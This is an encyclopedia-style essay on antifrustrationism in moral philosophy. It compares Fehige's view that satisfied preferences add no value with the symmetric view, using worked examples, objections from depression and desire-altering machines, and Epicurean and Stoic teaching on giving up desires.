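# Reducing preference frustration by changing desires instead of satisfying them

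## Preferences, frustration and the antifrustrationist ranking

Antifrustrationism is the view in moral philosophy that an unmet preference is bad and a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference at all. Christoph Fehige (1998) named the view and argued for it at length in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*. If he was right, a person who lacks something she wants would be as well off losing the desire as getting the thing. Epicurean, Stoic and Buddhist teachers gave advice along these lines in antiquity, and modern political philosophers have worried about a related problem, that some people want little because nobody ever offered them more.

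The view belongs to a family of theories on which a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. In *Preferences*, the volume that contains Fehige's chapter, Fehige and Wessels (1998) write that "morality is all about welfare, and welfare all about preferences", though they add that some people now think this belief unsound and old-fashioned. The volume closes with a symposium on "possible preferences". Most moral choices affect whether existing preferences are satisfied, but some also determine which preferences will exist. Conceiving a child is the dramatic case, since without a life there are no preferences, and matters of life and death took up most of the symposium. A pill, an advertisement or a piano lesson can also create a preference in someone who is already alive.

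### Terms

A preference, or desire (the words are interchangeable here), is an attitude in favour of some state of affairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives examples such as wanting a drink of water, wanting to know what became of an old friend, craving gin, and having world conquest as a goal. Philosophers disagree about whether these are all the same state of mind. But in each case the person would get what she wants if the world were a certain way, and the theories below require only that.

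Preferences also have a strength, which is how much the person wants the thing. Writers often express strength as a number. This is an idealization, since nobody has a unit for comparing a craving for gin with a wish for news of a friend, but it makes the disagreement between the theories much easier to see.

"Frustration" needs more care, because in ordinary English it names a feeling. Here a preference is satisfied if what the person wants is the case and frustrated if it is not, whatever she feels or knows. Suppose a woman wants her brother, who emigrated years ago, to be alive and well. He dies, and the news never reaches her. Her preference is frustrated, though her mood is the same as the day before. Now suppose instead that he is in good health and a false report of his death arrives. She grieves, and yet her preference about her brother is satisfied the whole time. (Her grief probably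 frustrates a different preference, the wish not to feel like this.)

Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, asks what the basic bad is if satisfied desire is the basic good, and discusses two main answers. On the Frustration View, the basic bad is an unmet desire. On the Aversion View, it is getting something one is averse to. Suppose a man would quite like an old schoolfriend to ring this evening, but nobody rings, and he has nothing against a quiet night. This is slightly bad for him on the Frustration View but not on the Aversion View. Critics of the Frustration View find it implausible that something could be bad for a person who is not at all bothered by it, but Heathwood thinks the view more plausible than they allow. The question matters more to antifrustrationists than to most, because they give satisfaction no positive value and so their theory depends entirely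 on the badness of unmet preferences. A reader who prefers the Aversion View would have to reformulate antifrustrationism as a theory about aversions.

### Three cases

Maria might want a house by the sea and have one, have no desire for one, or want one and not have it. Antifrustrationists and their main opponents agree that the last case is the worst for her, but disagree about how to rank the other two.

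Fehige's question is how a preference together with its satisfaction compares with the absence of that preference. It might be better, worse, equally good, or sometimes one and sometimes another. His answer is that they are equally good, other things being equal. On the symmetric view, by contrast, satisfied preferences add value just as frustrated ones subtract it, so wanting the house and having it comes out on top. If *w* is the strength of Maria's wish, the values are:

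| Maria's situation | Antifrustrationism | Symmetric view |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the house and has it | 0 | +*w* |
| Does not want the house | 0 | 0 |
| Wants the house and lacks it | −*w* | −*w* |

Skow, in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, describes how the symmetric view extends to a whole life. Each episode of satisfaction has a positive value and each episode of frustration a negative one, and the size of the value is the intensity of the desire multiplied by how long the episode lasts. The value of the life is the sum of the satisfactions minus the sum of the frustrations. The simplest antifrustrationist counterpart is the same calculation with the satisfactions struck out:

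- Symmetric view: value = Σ(intensity × duration of satisfied desires) − Σ(intensity × duration of frustrated desires)
- Antifrustrationism: value = −Σ(intensity × duration of frustrated desires)

The antifrustrationist total can never rise above zero, and no number of satisfied preferences does anything to make up for an unmet one. In *Minimalist views of wellbeing*, Ajantaival (2023) groups the symmetric view with other "good minus bad" theories, such as pleasure minus pain, and points out that they all depend on goods offsetting bads.

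*Preference Satisfaction and the Good*, published in Philosophy Now, compares a rural gardener, who has few preferences and satisfies most of them, with an urban professional, who has and satisfies many more but satisfies a smaller share. As an illustration with invented numbers, the gardener might satisfy 9 preferences out of 10 and the professional 70 out of 100, all equally strong and equally lasting. The symmetric view gives the gardener 8 and the professional 40, so it ranks the professional's life higher. Antifrustrationism gives them −1 and −30, so it ranks the gardener's life higher. Antifrustrationism ranks lives by total frustration rather than by success rate, so it would rank someone who satisfied 950 preferences out of 1,000 below the gardener, because that person would have a better rate but fifty times as much frustration.

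The article uses the two lives to make a fair complaint, that nobody knows how to count preferences. Wanting a quiet life could count as one preference or as a separate preference for each quiet evening. On the symmetric view, dividing a satisfied preference into several could inflate the total unless the strengths shrink to match. Antifrustrationists can ignore this problem for satisfied preferences, which score zero however finely one divides them, but they still face it for frustrated ones.

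The phrase "other things being equal" also matters in Fehige's claim, because preferences have effects. A person who lost her appetite would soon be in trouble, and a person who wants to learn Portuguese may meet her husband in the class. Antifrustrationists can count these effects, since the tie concerns only the preference and its satisfaction, with their further consequences held fixed.

### Arguments for the tie

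In Fehige's best-known example, we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give a woman called Kate a pill that makes her wish that this tree were red. Kate had no opinion about the tree before the pill, and now she has a wish that is satisfied. On the symmetric view, she is better off than before by an amount that matches the strength of the wish, and we could keep improving her life by creating and satisfying more wishes in the same way. Fehige asks, "have we really done her a favour?" He expects the answer no, and it is hard to give any other.

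If Kate had wished all along for a red tree, painting it would have done her some good, and if we gave her the pill without painting the tree, we would do her some harm. But creating the wish and satisfying it together seems to leave her no better or worse off. Fehige draws the general conclusion in a sentence quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*: "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences."

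Defenders of the symmetric view have a decent reply to the tree example. Kate's wish is presumably faint, since it concerns something far from her life and might cross her mind twice a year. The symmetric view therefore implies only a tiny benefit, which is hard to tell from none by intuition.

Derek Parfit's example of the addictive drug is a counterexample to this answer. Someone injects a woman with a drug whose only effect is that she wakes every morning with a strong desire for more of it. She always has a supply, so she can satisfy the desire at once. Taking the drug gives her no pleasure and does not damage her health. On the symmetric view, the injection should benefit her considerably, because it gives her a strong desire that is satisfied every day for the rest of her life. Parfit thought it implausible that it would benefit her at all. The antifrustrationist total is consistent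 with his view, because the injection adds nothing to it while the drug is available and makes her worse off on the first morning it is not.

The drug example is also confounded, because most people would hate to be addicts. Readers who recoil from the injection may be responding to the woman's existing wish to stay free of such a dependency, and a symmetric theorist can count the frustration of that wish against the injection. The theorist can also say that the desires that matter are the ones people have about their lives as a whole, and that hardly anyone wants a life with this routine in it. Neither reply helps much with Kate, who has no reason to mind an idle thought about a tree. The two examples are therefore more persuasive together than either is alone, though an opponent can still explain away each separately.

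The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer supplied a model that makes sense of both verdicts. It is a moral ledger in which creating an unsatisfied preference enters a debit, and satisfying the preference cancels the debit without adding a credit. The pill enters a debit for Kate and the red paint cancels it, so the balance is what it was before anyone interfered. The model also guards against misreading antifrustrationism as the absurd claim that people gain nothing from getting what they want. Once Kate has the wish, painting the tree benefits her by taking her from −*w* to 0, but it leaves her no better off than she would have been without the wish.

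The ledger is a weaker argument than the examples. A symmetric theorist can also keep a ledger, with a credit for each satisfied preference, and the bookkeeping gives us no way to tell which ledger is correct. Singer's model shows that the antifrustrationist verdicts are consistent with one another, but the reason to believe them has to come from the examples.

Another, more formal argument derives the ranking from what a person may permissibly choose. It compares three options that are otherwise alike: a preference exists and is satisfied, the same preference exists and is frustrated, or the preference never exists. It would be wrong to choose the frustrated preference when one could just as easily have satisfied it. The other two choices seem to wrong nobody. If we rank these two permissible options equally, above the impermissible one, and keep that ranking when only some of the options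 are available, we get antifrustrationism, on which having a satisfied preference is as good as not having the preference, and both are better than having it frustrated. The contestable premise is that never creating the preference is just as permissible as creating and satisfying it. Anyone who thinks a satisfied preference is a benefit will say that the person who passes it up has chosen something worse.

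### The hobby, and the price of the tie

The view has few defenders. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, names only two, Fehige and Handfield. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation sympathetic to the idea, lists eight works that criticize it, three of which appeared in 1996, before Fehige's chapter was in print.

The most natural objection starts from Heathwood's observation that introducing a friend to a hobby or a dish she will come to love seems to benefit her. Suppose a woman has never thought about climbing, so she has no unmet preference about it. A friend takes her along one Saturday, and a year later she climbs every weekend and would be miserable to stop. If new satisfied preferences are worth nothing, the friend has done her no good by giving her this one, which most people will find very hard to believe.

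An antifrustrationist can reply that climbing satisfied preferences the friend already had, for company, exercise, and weekends that were not dull. To test the tie properly, we have to imagine that she acquires only a wish to be halfway up a cliff, gets her wish, and gains nothing else that she wanted before. She then looks a lot like Kate. This is a good reply for someone who was bored or lonely, but it is less convincing for a friend who was quite content with her weekends and now has a passion instead of a pleasant routine. The antifrustrationist must either find some older preference that the climbing served or insist that she is no better off, and the belief that such a preference exists can start to look like an article of faith. A related worry is that people who care about almost nothing may have almost no frustrations, and yet something seems to be missing from their lives.

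Another objection concerns consistency. Nearly everyone agrees that giving a person a new desire that will go unmet harms her, so giving her one that will be met should help her. Fehige's examples suggest that the two cases differ, but they don't explain why, and the difference is built into the ledger from the start.

The most serious objection follows from the ceiling at zero. A life in which every preference is satisfied scores zero, the same as never having been born, so a single unmet preference makes a life worse for the person than no life at all. Dietz notes that Fehige saw and accepted these implications, but expects that many others would not. The ceiling also affects how bad death is. If a carefree teenager with few desires about her distant future dies young, the many preferences she would later have formed and satisfied do not count as a loss to her. On this view, her death is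 bad only so far as it frustrates what she wants or wanted.

Even a reader who rejects the tie at that scale may find it plausible for a single want. Maria, who wants the house by the sea and cannot have it, scores −*w*. If somebody gives her the house, she moves to 0 on the antifrustrationist scoring and to +*w* on the symmetric one. If she stops wanting it, which is desire removal, she moves to 0 on both. Antifrustrationists therefore have to rate losing the wish as highly as getting the house, while symmetric theorists rate it as half the improvement. But symmetric theorists face a difficulty with desire replacement. If Maria stops wanting the house and comes to want the flat she already lives in just as strongly, she reaches +*w*, the same score as if she had been given the house.

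These figures compare only Maria's final situations, not how she reached them. If not wanting the house is as good for her as having it, may she or anyone else try to make her stop wanting it?

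## The case for counting a removed desire as good as a satisfied one

An unmet desire is a mismatch between what someone wants and how things are, so in principle people can end it by changing either the world or the desire. Fehige and Wessels take this view in the 2023 version of *Desire-Oriented Theories of Welfare*, a chapter that appeared in The Oxford Handbook of Normative Ethics in 2026. They write that desires and the world are both "up for shaping", and they advise limiting new desires that risk going unmet.

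Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, starts from preference utilitarianism, the theory that an action is morally good if it brings about as much preference satisfaction as possible. Suppose Ann has a banana and wants an apple. We could fetch her an apple, or we could get her to prefer the banana. The theory favours neither option, because it values the match between what she wants and what she has, however we produce it. Yet most preference utilitarians consider only the first. Zinke quotes a remark by John Rawls that anyone who accepts such a theory has to be willing to trade her beliefs, goals and loyalties for different ones whenever the trade would leave her more satisfied on the whole. She thinks that anyone who permits only changes to the world must explain why people's current preferences should take priority over the ones they could have instead.

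This argument is about the burden of proof, but ordinary life also provides some evidence for the same conclusion. People often lose desires and rarely seem worse off. Tully (2017), in *Depression and the Problem of Absent Desires*, imagines that he once wanted to be an astronaut, never went to space, and long ago stopped caring. It seems clear to him that never having gone does him no harm now. If abandoned desires could still harm us, we would all be suffering from many frustrations left over from childhood.

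*The Desire Machine*, a paper on when it is rational to change what one wants, makes a related argument against judging every change of desire by the desires the person had beforehand. Wanting something tends to make a person bring it about, so losing the desire makes the outcome less likely. Her existing desires would therefore nearly always count against the loss, and we would have to conclude that growing up, which involves losing many desires, was a mistake.

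These arguments make it hard to deny that removing a desire can end a frustration. The man who no longer wants to go to space may be better off than one who still longs to go, but the arguments don't settle whether he is as well off as he would have been if he had gone.

### When only the desire can change

Zinke's main evidence is a pair of cases. In one, a teenage girl longs to be the next big pop star and has a terrible voice. Singing lessons won't help, so if her parents want her to have satisfied preferences, they can only try to change the ones she has. Zinke suggests that they show her other aims in life, or encourage an interest in painting or sport until she forgets about pop. (She also suggests introducing the girl to punk.)

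In the other case, a couple is planning a honeymoon. The bride wants to go to the mountains and the groom wants to go to the sea. They want to travel together and can't afford to visit both places, so no trip would satisfy them both. A friend who cares about preference satisfaction should therefore try to get one of them to want what the other wants.

The honeymoon example suits antifrustrationism particularly well. On that view, it is enough for the bride to stop minding where they go. On the symmetric view, the couple would do even better if she came to long for the sea as much as the groom does, and better again if both came to long for it more than either does now. Few friends would think that helping the couple includes making them both long for the sea more.

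However, Zinke's cases can't establish that removal is as good as satisfaction, because full satisfaction is out of reach in both of them. They compare losing a desire with going on being frustrated, and symmetric theorists agree that losing it is better. In a fairer test, the girl's parents could choose between an operation that would give her a fine voice and an equally easy way of getting her to lose interest in singing. Many parents would choose the operation without much thought. Antifrustrationists can answer, as they did about climbing, that the parents are counting things the girl would want anyway, such as applause and the company of other musicians. This is quite plausible for a passing wish, but harder to believe of an ambition around which she has organized most of her life.

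### Four outcomes for one person

An example with invented numbers shows where the two scorings differ. A retired man has a satisfied desire of strength 6 to live near his grandchildren and an unsatisfied desire of strength 4 to own a boat.

| What happens | Symmetric view | Antifrustrationism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 6 − 4 = 2 | −4 |
| He gets the boat | 6 + 4 = 10 | 0 |
| He stops wanting the boat | 6 | 0 |
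| He stops wanting the boat and comes to want, with strength 8, a garden he already has | 6 + 8 = 14 | 0 |

If a man would like a boat and all the remedies are free, symmetric theorists have to say that the best thing anyone can do for him is to give him a passion for his own flower beds. Antifrustrationists are indifferent between the remedies, so they can let cost decide.

Each option may also frustrate other desires. Suppose that paying for the boat would frustrate desires of his own or his family's with a total strength of 3, while either way of changing what he wants would frustrate desires with a total strength of 1. On antifrustrationism, the boat now scores −3 and either change of desire scores −1, so he should get over the boat. On the symmetric view, the boat scores 7, simply getting over it scores 5, and the passion for the garden scores 13, so he should get the boat if he can't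 acquire the passion.

The symmetric view permits a kind of disregard for what the man actually wants that antifrustrationism rules out. Suppose he still wants the boat but doesn't get it, and we give him a new, satisfied desire of strength 9. The symmetric total is 6 − 4 + 9 = 11, which beats the 10 he would have had with the boat. So a symmetric theorist can have reason to ignore his wish and compensate him by creating and satisfying a desire he never asked for. Under antifrustrationism, the new desire adds nothing, and he stays at −4 until someone gives him the boat or removes his desire for it. This is perhaps the best argument for counting removal and satisfaction as equally good, because it appeals to the same respect for a person's own wants that often leads people to object to removal.

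The manufactured desire can be for something more trivial than a garden. Hemmerich, a political theorist at the Technische Universität Darmstadt, sets out four principles that desire theorists could use to add up satisfactions and frustrations. Three of them count acquiring new desires and having them met as good for a person. He argues that all three imply, implausibly, that people benefit from forming desires that are trivially satisfied. He finds the fourth implausible for several other reasons, so he thinks avoiding the problem of trivial desires is not enough to make a theory acceptable.

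The advice to limit new desires also follows from the scoring. Suppose someone is considering a new ambition of strength *s*, with probability *p* of success, and nothing else she wants depends on it.

- Symmetric view: expected value = *ps* − (1 − *p*)*s* = *s*(2*p* − 1)
- Antifrustrationism: expected value = −(1 − *p*)*s*

A symmetric theorist thinks an ambition is worth having if success is more likely than failure. An antifrustrationist thinks it is never worth having for its own sake, and is harmless only if success is certain. An ambition of strength 5 with a nine-in-ten chance of success scores +4 on the symmetric view and −0.5 on antifrustrationism. In practice, antifrustrationists have less reason to avoid ambitions than this suggests, because most ambitions serve other desires. A student who wants to become a nurse also wants an income and something to do all day, and those desires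 will go unmet if she gives up the ambition.

Handfield (2011), in *Absent Desires*, offers a way to keep part of this position. Dietz lists him with Fehige as a defender of antifrustrationism, but Handfield argues that a satisfied desire and an absent one are incommensurate, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good either. If two options are equally good, making one slightly cheaper makes it the better choice, but if they are incommensurate, it may not. So on Handfield's view, the retired man could not choose between buying the boat and losing interest in it just by asking which was slightly cheaper. This seems closer to how people think about giving up an ambition, but it loses the simple rule that made antifrustrationism attractive as a guide to action.

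### The preference adjustment machine

If it is good to steer one girl away from pop music, it may also be good to adjust everybody's preferences about everything. Zinke imagines a preference adjustment machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences, then creates preferences of maximal strength for whatever is the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the person will passionately want it to be even. Plugging everybody in would maximize preference satisfaction, so a preference utilitarian who accepts changing preferences to fit the world, as well as satisfying them, seems to have a duty to do it. Zinke often finds this counterintuitive, and she addresses the rest of her paper to readers who share that reaction.

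Under antifrustrationism, removing a person's unmet desires is enough. Once the machine has done this, her score is 0, and making her care about fish can't raise it. An antifrustrationist therefore has no reason to take this second step, which is the silliest part of the example.

*The Desire Machine* describes neurosurgery that makes a person want everything that actually happens. She is never frustrated, so she has no motive to change anything and sinks into lethargy. She also comes to want all the injustice in the world. A machine that only deleted desires would not make her favour injustice, but she would stop minding it and have just as little motive to do anything.

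Antifrustrationists can object to the machine on practical grounds. A father who wants nothing to be different won't cook for his children, so their desires will go unmet. This is a good reason not to plug him in alone, but it doesn't apply if the machine also takes the children and keeps running, deleting each pang of hunger as it arises. Zinke mentions a starving man, Ben, and assumes that we should give him food instead of making him want to die. Antifrustrationists can agree that food is the better choice in any real famine, because nobody knows how to delete all of a starving man's frustrated desires. But if someone could delete all of Ben's desires, including his wish to live, antifrustrationists would have to count this as being as good for him as a meal. This is a serious objection to treating removed and satisfied desires as equally good, and pointing to practical difficulties doesn't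 answer it.

One could try to rule out the machine by requiring changes of desire to fit with what the person already wants. *The Desire Machine* considers a version on which a change is rational if it makes her desires more coherent. One rule of coherence is that she should not want what she knows to be impossible, which would give Zinke's would-be pop star a reason to move on. Replacing all of a person's desires at once, however, would be too abrupt to count as developing them. The paper argues that this proposal is too weak. A person with no desires has a perfectly coherent set, but we still think it would be better for her to have some. The proposal also shows at most that one ought not to enter the machine, since the life inside it still has the higher score.

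The paper's preferred solution is to weight desires by how fitting they are. A desire is fitting when its object is desirable, just as fear is fitting when its object is dangerous. The more fitting a satisfied desire is, the more it adds to a person's well-being, so someone who comes out of the machine wanting injustice and stagnation gains little. This means giving up the idea that a person's own wants determine what is good for her, which is a large concession for a desire theorist. Even if antifrustrationists were willing to make that concession, it would not help them, because they already value satisfied desires at zero. And if they weighted frustrations by fittingness, an unmet wish for an end to injustice would count as an especially bad frustration, so deleting it would become more urgent.

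Zinke proposes a rule of priority, which she calls the Preference Principle. We should first satisfy people's actual preferences, or at least those they have for their own sake and would keep after calm and informed reflection. We should change preferences only if satisfying them is impossible, for instance because they are unrealistic or conflict. Under this rule, Ann gets her apple and Ben his food, the parents may encourage painting, and no one goes into the machine.

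Zinke objects that preference utilitarians seem to have no grounds for adopting the rule. The obvious reasons concern a person's autonomy, her identity, or her authorship of her own preferences, and none of these has a natural place in a theory that counts satisfied preferences as the only good. Zinke suspects that most variants of the rule would face the same problem, and concludes that preference utilitarianism is at best incomplete.

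Antifrustrationists can't justify the rule as a basic principle either, only something like it as a rule of thumb. Changing desires is slow and unreliable, and trying to change them tends to frustrate other desires, such as the wish that nobody interfere with what one wants. Zinke answers that we would have to change that wish first. But the rule of thumb would no longer apply wherever somebody found an easy, reliable way to change people's desires.

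Zinke's rule also depends heavily on what "impossible" means. Few desires are strictly impossible to satisfy. Maria could perhaps have her house if she worked nights for twenty years, which would frustrate almost everything else she wants. If such conflicts count as impossibility, the rule allows a change of desire in many ordinary cases and starts to resemble the antifrustrationist's comparison of downsides. And some desires are impossible to satisfy only because of how other people behave, as when a woman wants to learn to read and nobody will teach her.

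### Depression

Depression suggests that losing desires can be harmful in itself. One of its main symptoms is anhedonia, a marked loss of interest or pleasure in almost all activities. Psychologists distinguish a deficit in wanting, where a person has little motivation to do things she used to enjoy, from a deficit in liking, where she does them but gets little pleasure. Both occur in some cases of major depression, and Tully describes how a deficit in liking can lead to a deficit in wanting. A person who enjoys her friends' company less looks forward to it less, which gives her less motive to see them, until she no longer wants to see them at all.

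Tully quotes the writer Andrew Solomon, who had dreamed all his life of publishing a novel. When his novel came out to good reviews, he was depressed and didn't care. Antifrustrationism implies that losing the desire was no loss to him, but most people would say it was a large part of what was wrong.

The usual reply is that a depressed person still has strong unmet desires. She may want to feel something, to care about her friends again, or to find eating lunch less of an effort. Suppose depression removes ten of her desires and leaves her with an unmet wish of strength 9 to feel otherwise. Under antifrustrationism, that wish alone puts her at −9, however many frustrations disappeared with the other desires. Tully grants that milder depression may often involve much frustration of this kind. The reply probably applies to most people with depression, since most of them strongly want it to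 end.

But this reply makes the harm depend on how much the person minds her depression. Suppose her depression deepens and she gradually stops caring whether she recovers, so her wish to feel otherwise falls in strength from 9 to 3 and then to nothing. If no other frustration replaces it, her score rises to zero. Tully takes it as uncontroversial that severe depression is worse than mild depression, but in this case the scoring ranks severe depression as better.

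Tully thinks that some people have in fact lost all their desires. Viktor Frankl, a psychiatrist who survived the Nazi concentration camps, described prisoners who one day lay down on their bunks and would not get up for roll call or meals, even when threatened or punished. If these prisoners wanted nothing, they had no unmet desires. Tully argues that desire theorists would then have to deny that the prisoners were badly off, that it would be good for them to be free, and that a beating would harm them. He finds this absurd and rejects desire theories altogether. It is hard to tell from the prisoners' behavior whether they wanted literally nothing, but the problem arises if even one person wants nothing. Mariqueo-Russell's *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being* treats a version of this objection as one of the four main challenges to the theory.

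Desire theorists could argue that Tully has missed a frustrated desire. The prisoners may have lost their ordinary desires but still wished they had them. Tully answers that animals and small children can be depressed too, and they probably have no desires about their own desires. Desire theorists could also appeal to what the prisoners would have wanted if they had been fully informed and thinking clearly. Tully doubts that information and reasoning can produce a desire in someone who has none to start from.

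Counting the desires they used to have would give the right result, since they had surely once wanted to be free. But antifrustrationists in particular cannot count past desires. If a desire could still be frustrated after the person had lost it, removing a desire would never end its frustration, and the retired man would stay at −4 even if he completely forgot about boats.

They have more hope in the suggestion that depression masks desires without destroying them. When people recover, most of their old desires come back, which would be a strange coincidence if the desires had not been there all along. Tully replies with the example of a depressed man who has lost his taste for lasagna, once his favourite food. A friend cooks it for him, and Tully can't see that this does the man any good. But the example is a weak test because, as Tully allows, the benefit might just be too small to notice.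 Under the definition of frustration used here, a desire can be frustrated whatever the person feels, so a prisoner with a masked wish for freedom could be as badly off as one who lay awake thinking about it.

If desires can be masked, it is hard to verify that one has been removed, which is a problem for the antifrustrationist remedy. Maria might sincerely report that she had got over the house when she had only stopped noticing that she wanted it. But masking doesn't explain every case. Some desires don't return after depression, and Tully points out that neurological damage could destroy whatever in the brain a person's desires depended on.

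The reply from unmet desires doesn't apply to a patient like that, because she has none, and her case is a bigger problem for antifrustrationism than for the symmetric view. Both views give her a score of zero, but a symmetric theorist can say that treatment would benefit her if she came to want things again and got most of them. On the antifrustrationist scoring, treatment can't raise her above zero and will lower her score as soon as one of her new desires goes unmet. Antifrustrationists can point out that her family badly want her back, but that makes her recovery good for her family rather than for her.

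## Epicurean, Stoic and Buddhist teaching on having fewer desires

Epicurus, the Stoics and the Buddha taught people to give up desires deliberately and promised them a better life. Antifrustrationists can claim some support from these teachings, but less than it first appears, because the teachers mostly had other reasons for giving up desires.

### Epicurus

Epicurus founded his school in Athens around 300 BC and taught that only pleasure is good in itself. The Roman Stoic Seneca repeats Epicurus's advice to a minister of state called Idomeneus in *On the Renown which my Writings will Bring you*, a letter to his friend Lucilius. To make a man called Pythocles rich, Idomeneus should "not add to his store of money, but subtract from his desires". Seneca thinks that subtracting from Pythocles's desires would also bring him honour, lasting pleasure and a full life.

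Antifrustrationists would think it equally good for Pythocles to get the money he wants or to lose the desire for it. Epicurus favored losing the desire because he thought money wouldn't satisfy it. O'Keefe (2021), in *The Normativity of Nature in Epicurean Ethics and Politics*, cites Epicurus's doctrine that natural wealth is limited and easy to acquire, whereas wealth as defined by "groundless opinion" has no limit. A man who wants to be richer will still want that after a windfall. Epicurus's advice therefore doesn't depend on the view that satisfying a desire and removing it are equally good, and a symmetric theorist who agreed with him about money could give the same advice.

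He did not want people to give up all their desires. Epicurus, in *Letter to Menoikeus* (translated in 2011), divides them into three kinds, which ancient commentators illustrate with examples:

- Natural and necessary desires are for things we need for happiness, for bodily health or for life itself, such as a drink when we are thirsty.
- Natural but unnecessary desires are for things we can do without, such as expensive food. Epicureans put sex here too.
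- Empty desires come from false beliefs. Examples are the desires for crowns, for statues in one's honour and for immortality.

In this scheme, a desire's category can depend on the person's attitude toward it. O'Keefe discusses an interpretation by Julia Annas, a historian of ancient philosophy, that uses lobster as an example. A hungry man who wants lobster has a natural but unnecessary desire, as long as he would happily eat something else. If he comes to believe that he needs lobster and is upset when there is none, his desire has become empty. O'Keefe thinks Annas is partly right, though the ancient reports don't entirely agree. One classes any desire for a particular sort of food, clothing or sex as empty, and O'Keefe suggests that its author had in mind people who think they need that sort.

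Epicureans advise satisfying necessary desires, which is usually easy, and allow indulging unnecessary natural ones when they do no harm. O'Keefe explains that argument can't remove natural desires because they don't rest on beliefs, so a wise person can only manage the harmful ones, much as he manages his anger. Empty desires, the third kind, do rest on beliefs, so reasoning can remove them. Epicurus argues that death is nothing to us, since we no longer exist once it comes, and he expects anyone who accepts this to stop wanting immortality and enjoy a mortal life more. Similarly, some people want fame because they think it will protect them from others. If they see that it won't, they can stop wanting it, but they still want safety and need a better way to get it.

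Epicurus could also deal with the case of Ben, Zinke's starving man, more easily than antifrustrationists can. He classes hunger as a natural and necessary desire, and nobody can argue Ben out of it. Seneca writes that "the belly will not listen to advice," though he adds that it takes little to satisfy.

Epicurus comes closest to antifrustrationism in his view of extra satisfied desires. He writes that once we are free of pain and fear, we need no further pleasure. His followers thought that eating meat or drinking exotic wine merely varied a person's pleasure. An Epicurean would therefore see no point in giving Kate a pill that made her want a tree to be red, even if it already was.

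But Epicurus also thought that being free of pain and fear was a pleasure in its own right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Epicurus describes a dispute about this with the Cyrenaics, a rival school that recommended having more desires and finding new ways to satisfy them. The Cyrenaics thought that being free of pain was neutral, and Cicero later agreed. Antifrustrationists agree with Epicurus that adding satisfied desires can't improve a life without frustration, but like the Cyrenaics, they consider such a life neutral.

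This affects how much a small trouble matters. Suppose an Epicurean scores a life without pain or fear at 100, and a life with one lasting trouble of strength 3 at 97. An antifrustrationist would score the same two lives at 0 and −3. Both score never having lived at 0, so one trouble makes a life worse than no life for the antifrustrationist, but only slightly less good for the Epicurean. Epicurus rejected the poet's line that it is good never to have been born, and asked why anyone who repeats it and means it doesn't leave life, which is easily done. Antifrustrationists can answer that people who are already alive usually have desires that death would frustrate.

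Epicurus also recognized fewer harms than antifrustrationists do. He thought good and evil consist in sensation, so on his view the woman whose brother has died without her knowing has not been harmed. He was a hedonist, and unmet desires worried him only because they hurt or disturb people.

### The Stoics

Epictetus, who was born into slavery and later taught philosophy in Greece, lived about four centuries after Epicurus. The *Handbook of Epictetus*, a short collection of his teaching, begins by separating what is up to us from what is not. Our opinions, impulses, desires and aversions are up to us, while our bodies, possessions, reputations and public offices are not. Anyone who desires what is not up to us is "bound to be unfortunate". Epictetus tells learners to give up desire completely for now. His best-known advice is not to seek to have events happen as you want, but to "want them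 to happen as they do happen".

Epictetus did not want his students to be lethargic, though the last piece of advice, taken alone, seems to recommend the condition of the neurosurgery patient in *The Desire Machine*, who wants whatever happens and sinks into lethargy. He tells his students to live as they would behave at a banquet, taking a polite helping when a dish comes round and not grabbing at it before it arrives. He thinks winning at the Olympics is a fine thing, and tells anyone who wants to compete to think first about the diet, the sprained ankles and the likelihood of losing.

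A Stoic can give up the desire for wealth and still choose to earn a living, because Stoics distinguish what is good from what is worth choosing. They held that only virtue is good and only vice is bad. Everything else is indifferent, but some indifferent things, such as health and money, are "preferred" because they suit human nature. A sensible person chooses them over illness and poverty when this doesn't require her to act badly. Someone who is desperate for money has misjudged its value, and giving up the desire corrects that judgement. As Epictetus puts it, "What upsets people is not things themselves but their judgments about the things." He also imagines friends asking a Stoic to get money so that they can have some too. The Stoic agrees, provided he can keep his self-respect: "show me the way and I will get it."

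Stoics also act "with reservation". In the usual Stoic formula, the wise man sets out to do something on the condition that nothing happens to stop him. While Epictetus's learner suspends desire, he may still use impulse, the ordinary push towards doing something, but only lightly and with reservation. *Desire and impulse in Epictetus and the Older Stoics* cites this advice as evidence that Epictetus distinguished desire from impulse. Scholars debate how reservation works. Brennan's *Reservation in Stoic Ethics* builds on the work of Brad Inwood, who made reservation central to Stoic psychology, and tries to improve on his account.

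Stoic reservation ought to interest antifrustrationists, who otherwise have to count the risk of frustration against any ambition that might fail. If a woman wants to succeed only on the condition that nothing prevents her, and something does, her wish isn't frustrated, because its condition wasn't met. Her expected frustration is then zero, however ambitious she is. The condition seems too broad, though, because nearly every failure happens when something prevents success. A wish with that condition could hardly ever be frustrated, and it is not clear that she still wants to succeed in the ordinary sense.

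Epictetus advises a man going to the public baths to remember that people there splash, jostle and steal, and to tell himself that he wants both to bathe and to keep his choices in accord with nature. If something stops him bathing, he can console himself that bathing was not all he wanted, and that getting annoyed would defeat his other wish. On the symmetric view, keeping his temper can make up for the missed bath. Antifrustrationists cannot accept this consolation, because they hold that a satisfied desire never compensates for an unmet one. If he really wanted the bath, that desire is still frustrated. A Stoic can avoid this conclusion only by adding that the bath was never a good, so missing it does the man no harm.

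Some of Epictetus's advice is harder to accept. He says that a man kissing his wife or child should tell himself that he is kissing a human being, so that he will not be upset when that person dies. Sherman (2023), in *Stoic Consolations*, explains that the Stoics saw attachment as a problem because it exposes us to loss, and tried to build resilience by re-educating ordinary emotions. Even if this training works, it may not remove the frustration. Under the definition used here, a father who has learned not to grieve for his daughter still has an unmet preference if he wants her to be alive. He would have to stop wanting this, or want it only as a preferred indifferent, and few parents would consider either change an improvement.

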